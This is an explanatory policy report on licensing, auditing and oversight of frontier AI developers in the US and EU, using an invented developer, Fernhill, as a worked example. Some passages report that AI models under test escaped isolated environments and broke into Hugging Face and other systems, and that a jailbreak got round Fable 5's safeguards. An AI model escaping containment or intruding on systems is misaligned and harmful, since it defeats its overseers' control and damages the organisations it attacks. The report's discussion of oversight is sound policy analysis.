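# Mandatory licensing and independent auditing of advanced AI: who supports it, who objects, and why

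## What would an AI licence require, and what would an audit require?

Licensing and independent auditing are two ways for a government to oversee the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A licence is official permission that a developer needs to train, release or sell an AI system. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, with access to information that the public does not see. Banks need a licence to take deposits, and listed companies need an audit of their accounts. Whether AI developers should need either is now disputed in the United States and, in a different form, in the European Union.

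The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which legislators usually define by the computing power used in training. Legislators focus on a few large-scale harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, finds that all the American state bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over the model itself.

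### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Engineers might give the model two hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. An audit examines the company that developed the model. The auditor asks whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether it ran them on the version it later sold, who saw the results and who approved the release. The auditor reads the evaluation results as part of this work. A company with a harmless model can therefore fail an audit because it tested late or kept no records, and one with a dangerous model can pass if the standard is the company's own safety plan and that plan is weak.

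Commentary on the laws often conflates compliance audits with outside testing of models. CSIS discusses both under the heading of third-party evaluations. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the new duty in Illinois as an annual audit of compliance, while the European duty is to let outsiders test a model.

It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party check, the developer's own staff examine its work. A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in the business, such as a corporate customer who inspects before buying or a consultant whom the developer hires for advice. A third-party check comes from an outsider without such a stake. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays is hard to classify. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts an evaluator as independent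 only if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Read strictly, that would exclude an evaluator who relies on one client's fees for income, but the definition sets no threshold for how large a fee counts as dependence.

### Five instruments, from the weakest to the strongest

Registration, disclosure, audit, approval and licensing differ in what the developer must do, in who makes the decision and in what a failure costs.

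| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who decides | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Notify an authority that the company or model exists | Nobody judges safety; an official files the notice | A penalty for not filing |
| Public disclosure | Publish a safety plan, and usually report serious incidents | The developer writes the plan; readers judge it | A penalty for silence or false statements; bad publicity |
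| Independent audit | Open records, staff and sometimes models to an outsider | The auditor judges practice against the standard | An adverse report, plus any penalty the law attaches; the model usually stays on sale |
| Pre-release approval | Submit each new model for review, and wait | A public authority | No release, or release on conditions |
| Licence to operate as a developer | Show that the company is fit to build such models, and stay fit | A public authority | Suspension or loss of the licence, which stops all the work it covers |

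Fernhill, an invented developer, has one new model, Fernhill 4. In the company's own tests, the model found exploitable flaws in widely used software. Fernhill then added filters that blocked 97% of requests for help finding such flaws. The managers want to release the model in March.

If the law requires only registration, Fernhill submits a form with the model's name and the computing power behind it, and releases the model in March. The authority then knows whom to call if something goes wrong. Article 52(1) of the EU's AI Act imposes a roughly similar duty to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to settle their safety frameworks within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

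A disclosure law makes Fernhill publish that framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. If the framework promises filters that stop "most" dangerous requests, filters that stop 97 per cent meet that promise. Critics may call the promise weak, and newspapers may report it, but Fernhill has broken no rule and the release goes ahead in March.

An auditor with access to the company's logs can find breaches that can't be found by reading the framework. Fernhill measured its 97 per cent figure in January and retrained the model in February, but its framework requires tests on the final version, so the auditor records a failure. The statute determines whether anyone outside the company is told and whether the company is fined. If the audit is annual, Fernhill 4 may have been on sale for months before the report arrives.

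Pre-release approval makes the company wait instead. Fernhill files its evidence, and an official asks for new tests on the February version, which put the figure at 88 per cent. The agency allows access only for vetted security firms, so March passes without a general release. This protects the public if the agency is right about the risk, but Fernhill and its customers lose out if it is slow or mistaken. Fernhill will have to apply again for Fernhill 5.

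A developer licence applies to the company. The agency examined Fernhill's security, safety staff and incident records two years ago, and Fernhill, now licensed, might release version 4 without further permission. Day to day, this can be less of a burden than getting approval for each model, but a developer licence ranks higher because of the sanction. If the agency learns that the managers knew about the February retraining and hid it, it can suspend the licence, and Fernhill must stop work on every model the licence covers, including older ones that nobody thinks are dangerous.

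Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the general case for rules that apply to companies. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the computing threshold that California legislators had proposed. A rule triggered by a company's yearly spending on research or computing would still have covered OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan address whom to cover but leave open how strict the duties should be, so a legislator could accept their whole argument and still require only disclosure from large developers.

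The ranking is also less exact than it looks in a table. A licensing law would normally make registration, disclosure and audits conditions of the licence. An audit law that lets a regulator halt a model after a bad report could restrict developers more than an approval system in which an understaffed agency approves everything.

### From the 2023 hearing to the laws of 2026

American proposals began near the strong end of this range and have mostly moved down it.

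- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured licences for the most capable models.
- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit them. Congress did not enact it.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It also contained a duty to be able to shut a model down, and duties for auditors and for operators of computing clusters.
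- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which in its final form resembles SB 53.
- 2026: Illinois adopted SB 315, with annual independent audits from 2028. In June the White House set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release and, separately, restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models under export-control law.

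New York's bill originally required third-party checks, according to CSIS, but the requirement was removed before the bill was signed. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. The final text requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept its requirement, and a Michigan bill that was still far from passage when CSIS wrote also contains one. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while those closest to existing industry practice became law. That accurately describes votes up to June 2026, but it is evidence of what legislatures would pass and little evidence of what works. It also predates a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

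As of December 2026, federal AI safeguards in the United States remain largely voluntary. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment, or means of suspending dangerous systems, but none has become law. Tam reports that California's law took effect in January 2026. CSIS gives January 2027, but a California bill signed in early autumn ordinarily takes effect on the following 1 January, which supports Tam's date. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has a narrower statute on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. None of the state laws in these two surveys requires official approval before a release.

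### The European rules

CSIS judges that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The AI Act puts basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on all providers of general-purpose models above a low threshold. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not require outsiders to do the evaluation. The systemic-risk category covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can also designate smaller models.

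Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories must, with exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must receive adequate access and resources, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate time for this work for most risks. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they meet the Act, although, according to its opening section, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

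A developer does not need an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on the relevant capability benchmarks, apart from immaterial gains, and open no materially different route to harm. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The developer makes both judgements itself and justifies them in a report to the AI Office. During drafting, the think tank interface asked for third-party assessment by default, with a failed four-week search as the only exemption. The final text kept that exemption and added the one for similar models. According to CSIS, companies complained that any such duty went beyond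 the Act, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

None of this amounts to a licence. Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but under Measure 4.1 the signatory decides whether they are, using criteria it has written and justified in its own framework. The signatory must send its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company does not have to wait for an answer at any step. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see less than the AI Office does. Under the Code, Fernhill could release in March if outsiders had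 tested the February version and Fernhill itself judged 88 per cent good enough.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither it nor the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are on the list. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act, but the explicit duty to use external evaluators appears only in the Code. A company outside the Code could therefore rely on its own testing, but would have to persuade the Commission that this was enough.

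For a year the Commission could do little about any of this. The duties applied from August 2025, but only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains, did the Commission gain the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. The powers form a sequence:

1. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may request documents and information from a developer.
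2. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* stresses that it can demand access to the model and even to source code, with fines for refusal.
3. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request steps towards compliance. It may also request measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

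Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU can also take a model off the market, although it does not have to approve the model before release. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

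The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a report in the German trade publication etailment. By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises,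 three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the most demanding European duties still rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Under the Code, the first claim is true of the decision to release a model but too sweeping about testing, at least where an outside evaluator has done it.

### The parties to the dispute

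AI companies disagree, as the signatures on the Code show. They have also changed position. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, and it counts the disclosure framework that Anthropic later drafted for legislators among the lightest of the nine it compares. Trade groups represent both large firms that could afford an audit and small ones that might not be able to. Developers of open-weight models face a further difficulty because they cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its numerical parameters, which let anyone with the hardware run and alter it.

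Civil society groups are also divided. The groups behind the open letter want Europe's rules for frontier models enforced, with penalties up to fines and removal from the market. Other organisations care more about how employers, police forces and public agencies use AI than about the underlying models. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, disagree over whether audits would hold companies to account or make them look respectable. People who have left AI companies or government posts have inside knowledge, but they also disagree. Some favour binding controls, while others are wary of giving any agency the power to decide which models the public may use.

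## Why do some groups want government permission before release?

Some economists, campaigners and members of Congress think that disclosure and audits still let the developer decide whether to release a model, and that a public authority should be able to refuse. The argument predates the current bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the capabilities spread easily to other people. The paper called for safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, and included licences among the options.

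The economist Jeffrey D. Sachs made the case in stronger terms in October 2026, in an article for Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Anthropic was then preparing to offer its shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, and Sachs wanted Congress to pass a licensing law first. His reasoning, together with a complaint about company promises that Senator Bernie Sanders presses, comes to this:

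1. Some harms from advanced AI would be so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
2. Lawsuits and insurance therefore cannot deter companies from risking them.
3. Voluntary promises do not fill the gap, because companies have weakened or broken them.
4. So a public authority must be able to refuse permission beforehand.

### Harm beyond compensation

Sachs begins with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. He regards it as a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement will deal with the harm a company does to others. After an explosion at a chemical plant, victims can draw on the owner's insurance or a compensation fund. No fund could compensate for the kind of catastrophe that AI companies themselves describe. Sachs cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic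 or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. He adds that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

If such a catastrophe happened, the point about compensation would be true almost by definition. The quotations are weaker evidence of how likely one is, because Amodei's figure is a personal estimate and companies have a legal reason to mention every danger in a prospectus. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosures approved by the regulator limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

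The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence that developers can lose control of their models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. But the damage was far less serious than mass deaths, and the victims were organisations that could, at least in principle, sue. Irreparable harm is therefore a good reason to control the few models that might contribute to mass deaths or permanently escape control, but not to license the maker of a hiring tool, whose victims can go to court.

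### What lawsuits and investors can do

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer from the previous section, is worth $50 billion, and a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million. But the owners can lose only their $50 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million. A release that earns them $100 million looks worthwhile to them, even though the expected damage is five times that amount. Insurance narrows the gap only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

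David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the ordinary incentives are stronger than this suggests. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He added that customers already avoid unpredictable models, so giving up some power for reliability is good business. He also objected to any approval process that "supersedes product liability". That worry deserves attention from supporters of licensing, since a company might cite its licence as a defence in court.

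Sacks is right that lawsuits deter something. The loss of $50 billion would ruin Fernhill, and the controls it builds against ordinary claims might also prevent a disaster. But his example is a cyberattack, for which a very large company could often pay. He does not address damage that exceeds a company's whole value, and lawsuits give its owners no incentive to prevent the excess. It is therefore more accurate to say that lawsuits deter too little than that they "cannot deter". Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor quoted in the Hindustan Times, answered doubts about the share offering by saying that "the market knows how to price risk". Investors can price the risk to shareholders, but they have much less reason to price losses that fall on everyone else.

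Commentators also disagree about whether a stock market listing would make an AI company more careful. Sachs expects it to make a company less careful. He says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, and that once pension and index funds hold the shares, tens of millions of households will have a stake in opposing a slowdown. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that a listing would encourage care because investors want to know that a company can supervise the AI agents on which its business depends. It suggests that Congress could build on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their financial controls and, at many listed companies, an independent auditor to verify the assessment. Both predictions may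 come true, since shareholders gain from audits that prevent expensive failures but lose money if an order keeps a product off the market for a year.

### Promises that outsiders cannot enforce

Senator Bernie Sanders's office has collected AI companies' statements about when they would stop or pause development. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system went beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards did not keep pace with them. Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these statements.

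That charge is harder to prove than it sounds, because each promise had a condition and each company judges for itself whether that condition has been met. "No meaningful steps" is also too sweeping for Anthropic, which, The Korea Times reports, has given six outside researchers the same access as employees and plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on independent assessment, though neither measure obliges it to stop anything. The record supports the narrower claim that nobody outside the companies can enforce the promises, which is enough for the argument that government permission should be required.

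Sacks instead argues that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down now without a law. To him, demanding regulation first looks like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He may be right that the two companies can slow down on their own, but a voluntary slowdown by two competitors lasts only until one of them changes its mind.

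### From prevention to permission

These premises show that someone must be able to act before the worst harm occurs, but a government could do that without licences, through binding standards or a power to halt a model at the first sign of danger. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, prefers that route. It wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Requiring permission before release works better where harm would spread too fast for a halt, or where the model is open-weight and its developer cannot recall it. But it depends on the regulator being able to recognise an unsafe model, which is far from certain.

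Foreign competition is the other main objection. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement, and if it stays out, American licences would slow only American companies. Sachs replies that states solve such problems through treaties with inspection, as they did for nuclear weapons. He notes that the most advanced chips come from a few factories and that frontier training needs huge data centres, so inspectors could count the chips and data centres. This makes a treaty look verifiable but not necessarily likely, and Sachs himself complains that Washington has not offered Beijing a verifiable deal.

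His own plan uses the stock market as the lever. He wants the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027 to pass a law within a hundred days under which no frontier developer could offer shares without a federal licence. The conditions would include:

- independent evaluation before deployment
- insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harm
- official power to pause training or deployment, whatever the company has agreed to pay for computing

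Already listed companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work. Read literally, the plan would not cover a developer that stays private, although a model's danger does not depend on who owns its developer. Sachs also warns that no administration should use licences to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. He calls for "defined procedures" to prevent executives from judging themselves, but does not say which procedures would restrain a president.

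The author Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer also want to stop the listings, according to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message*, but they worry mostly about debt, doubtful profits and ordinary investors.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published an outline for legislation that was the most detailed American licensing proposal of the autumn. She has not yet turned the outline into a bill. She wants every AI company that does business in the United States to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Her proposal combines a developer licence with pre-release approval.

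Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main terms.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who grants the charter | Congress, for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new National AI Charter Authority, for smaller ones |
| Duration | Ten years, then reapproval |
| Testing | High-risk systems must prove safe in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release; officials and certified non-profits may test them in use |
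| Board | Seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate |
| Executives | Quarterly safety and compliance certificates, under penalty of perjury |
| Emergencies | A shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors can trigger by direct order |
| Structure | A company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both; no role in search or social media |
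| State law | States may adopt stricter protections, and their attorneys general may enforce the federal terms |

A company that breaks the terms could lose its charter and its right to operate. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's reason for requiring permission before release overlaps with Sachs's. In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), she argues that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter a repeat. But much of her framework concerns market power. She wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the AI developers that depend on them. When asked on 1 December whether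 Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

Such a split might make the market fairer, but it would do little about a dangerous model from an independent company. The same goes for the framework's rules on copyright, pay and union bargaining. Jayapal defends the framework's breadth by arguing that when Congress treats privacy, child safety and monopoly as separate issues, lobbyists stall the bills one at a time. But a legislator who fears only catastrophe must either accept a programme for restructuring the whole industry or strip it out.

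Important terms are still unclear. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework neither defines "AI company" nor explains how the ownership limits apply to particular corporate structures. It is unclear, for example, whether a hospital that adapts someone else's model would need a charter. Jayapal's article has a similar problem. She would ban the deployment of models with "rogue capabilities", including any that could "facilitate crime". A model that writes a good business letter can also write a fraudulent one, so on a literal reading few general-purpose models would pass. And if Congress votes on each large company's charter, legislators gain the same kind of power to grant or withhold favours that Sachs fears a president would have.

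Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsed the plan. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, she compares AI developers with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which must accept government conditions before they can open. Sachs likewise writes that licensing made medicines, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying those industries. The comparison shows that Americans already accept licences for dangerous work, but neither Khan nor Sachs considers how slower approval has harmed patients, passengers or electricity users.

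Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, also praised the plan. Dayen (2026), introducing his interview with Jayapal on *Organized Money*, a podcast of the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, asked sceptically why Congress needs new regulations if the government does not enforce existing law. According to her announcement, existing laws would stay in force, Congress would confirm that they apply to AI, and a company could also lose its charter for a breach. This only partly answers Dayen's question, because a heavier penalty would not make officials more willing to enforce the law.

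President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, have publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Binding standards without a licence

Many of the groups that want compulsory rules have not asked for licences. On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has published. The signatories include consumer groups (Consumer Reports, Public Citizen), AI safety organisations (the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund), Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The individuals include Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research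 Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI.

The signatories call their demands a minimum. They want the government, not the companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also want audits of AI models to be compulsory and independent, because voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They say states should remain free to go further than Congress. They want more examination of models before deployment, both inside and outside the companies, but they do not ask that developers get government approval first.

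Under such standards, Fernhill would break the law if it released a model that fell short, and an auditor might catch the violation. But if the authority did nothing, the release would go ahead in March, whereas a licence requirement would keep the model off the market. Supporters of standards must therefore worry about an agency that misses violations, while supporters of licences must worry about one that delays applications. The two approaches are compatible. For example, the Tech Oversight Project signed the letter and welcomed Jayapal's charter two weeks later.

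### The view that licensing is too weak

People who think nobody knows how to control a system more capable than humans see a flaw in licensing, because an official could still grant a licence for one. Sanders announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, after introducing a bill in March to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law (U.S. Senate (2026)). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban outright. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the legislation on 23 September.

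Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and their own licensing system for other advanced AI. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be forced to dissolve.

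The summer's incidents support these groups' case for starting oversight before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule covering only release would not have applied to them. Plans filed before development and official monitoring throughout a model's life would at least cover the period when those failures occurred.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weak point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something well beyond human ability. Because the definition includes systems that only "match" humans, the ban might cover models already on sale. Axios notes that on the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI's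 president said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Casar also wants to ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans, and a court could find that capacity in many existing chatbots.

Several current employees of AI companies back the bill, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" on the present path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the September letter, credited Sanders and Casar with raising the subject but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledges that others reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the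 government to seek such an agreement but would not delay the American pause until one is reached.

In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, with a budget of at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). By that reasoning, someone could support a halt now and a licensing law later.

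### Public opinion

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI and want more regulation. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", though the Associated Press doesn't give the full question or the sample size. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier that year, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans.

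More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues note. That answer combines two subjects, and data centres bring local disputes that have little to do with model safety. In another recent AP-NORC survey, cited by the Los Angeles Times, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

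None of these findings is about licensing. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast might favour a charter, an annual audit or an outright ban, and might change her mind if she learned that a licence could delay a product she uses.

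## What happened when the White House restricted releases without a licensing law?

Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration influenced who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases even though Congress had passed no licensing law. Officials used a legal power only once and otherwise made requests.

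### The request about Mythos

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It shared the model with a limited group of organisations rather than releasing it to the public. When it proposed adding about 70 more, for roughly 120 in total, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried that the model's capabilities would reach the wrong hands. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that they also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new customers and the government at once. Anthropic disputed the second point, with a spokesperson saying "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

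The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for deciding when to try. Transformer notes that Anthropic could, in theory, have refused. But refusing would have been risky, because the company had only just begun to repair relations with the administration after denying the military unconditional use of its software. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

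### From compulsory review to a voluntary one

In early May the administration was considering compulsory government oversight of models before release, according to a New York Times report relayed in Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to be able to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that models which might create vulnerabilities could be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser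 in March, soon played down the comparison.

By 21 May the draft order was entirely voluntary. Developers could give the government access up to 90 days before release, and a clause ruled out reading the order as a licensing requirement. Trump still canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump's supporters were divided, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had just asked him to make testing mandatory.

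### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with the maximum period of government access cut to 30 days. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
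2. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so a review could begin well ahead of a public launch. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could help with biological weapons and still fall outside the process. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find a serious danger, and the law firm Jones Walker concludes that it lacks "the ability to say no". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the order largely as an extension of existing practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let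 the Commerce Department test their models before release.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give to government departments, so the order did not stop officials from restricting a model under one of those laws. Section 5 also contains the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought a review was slow or mistaken could not use the order as grounds to sue.

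### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The agencies had not yet designed the voluntary framework, which was due in August.

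The administration was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Giving the government's side in public, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

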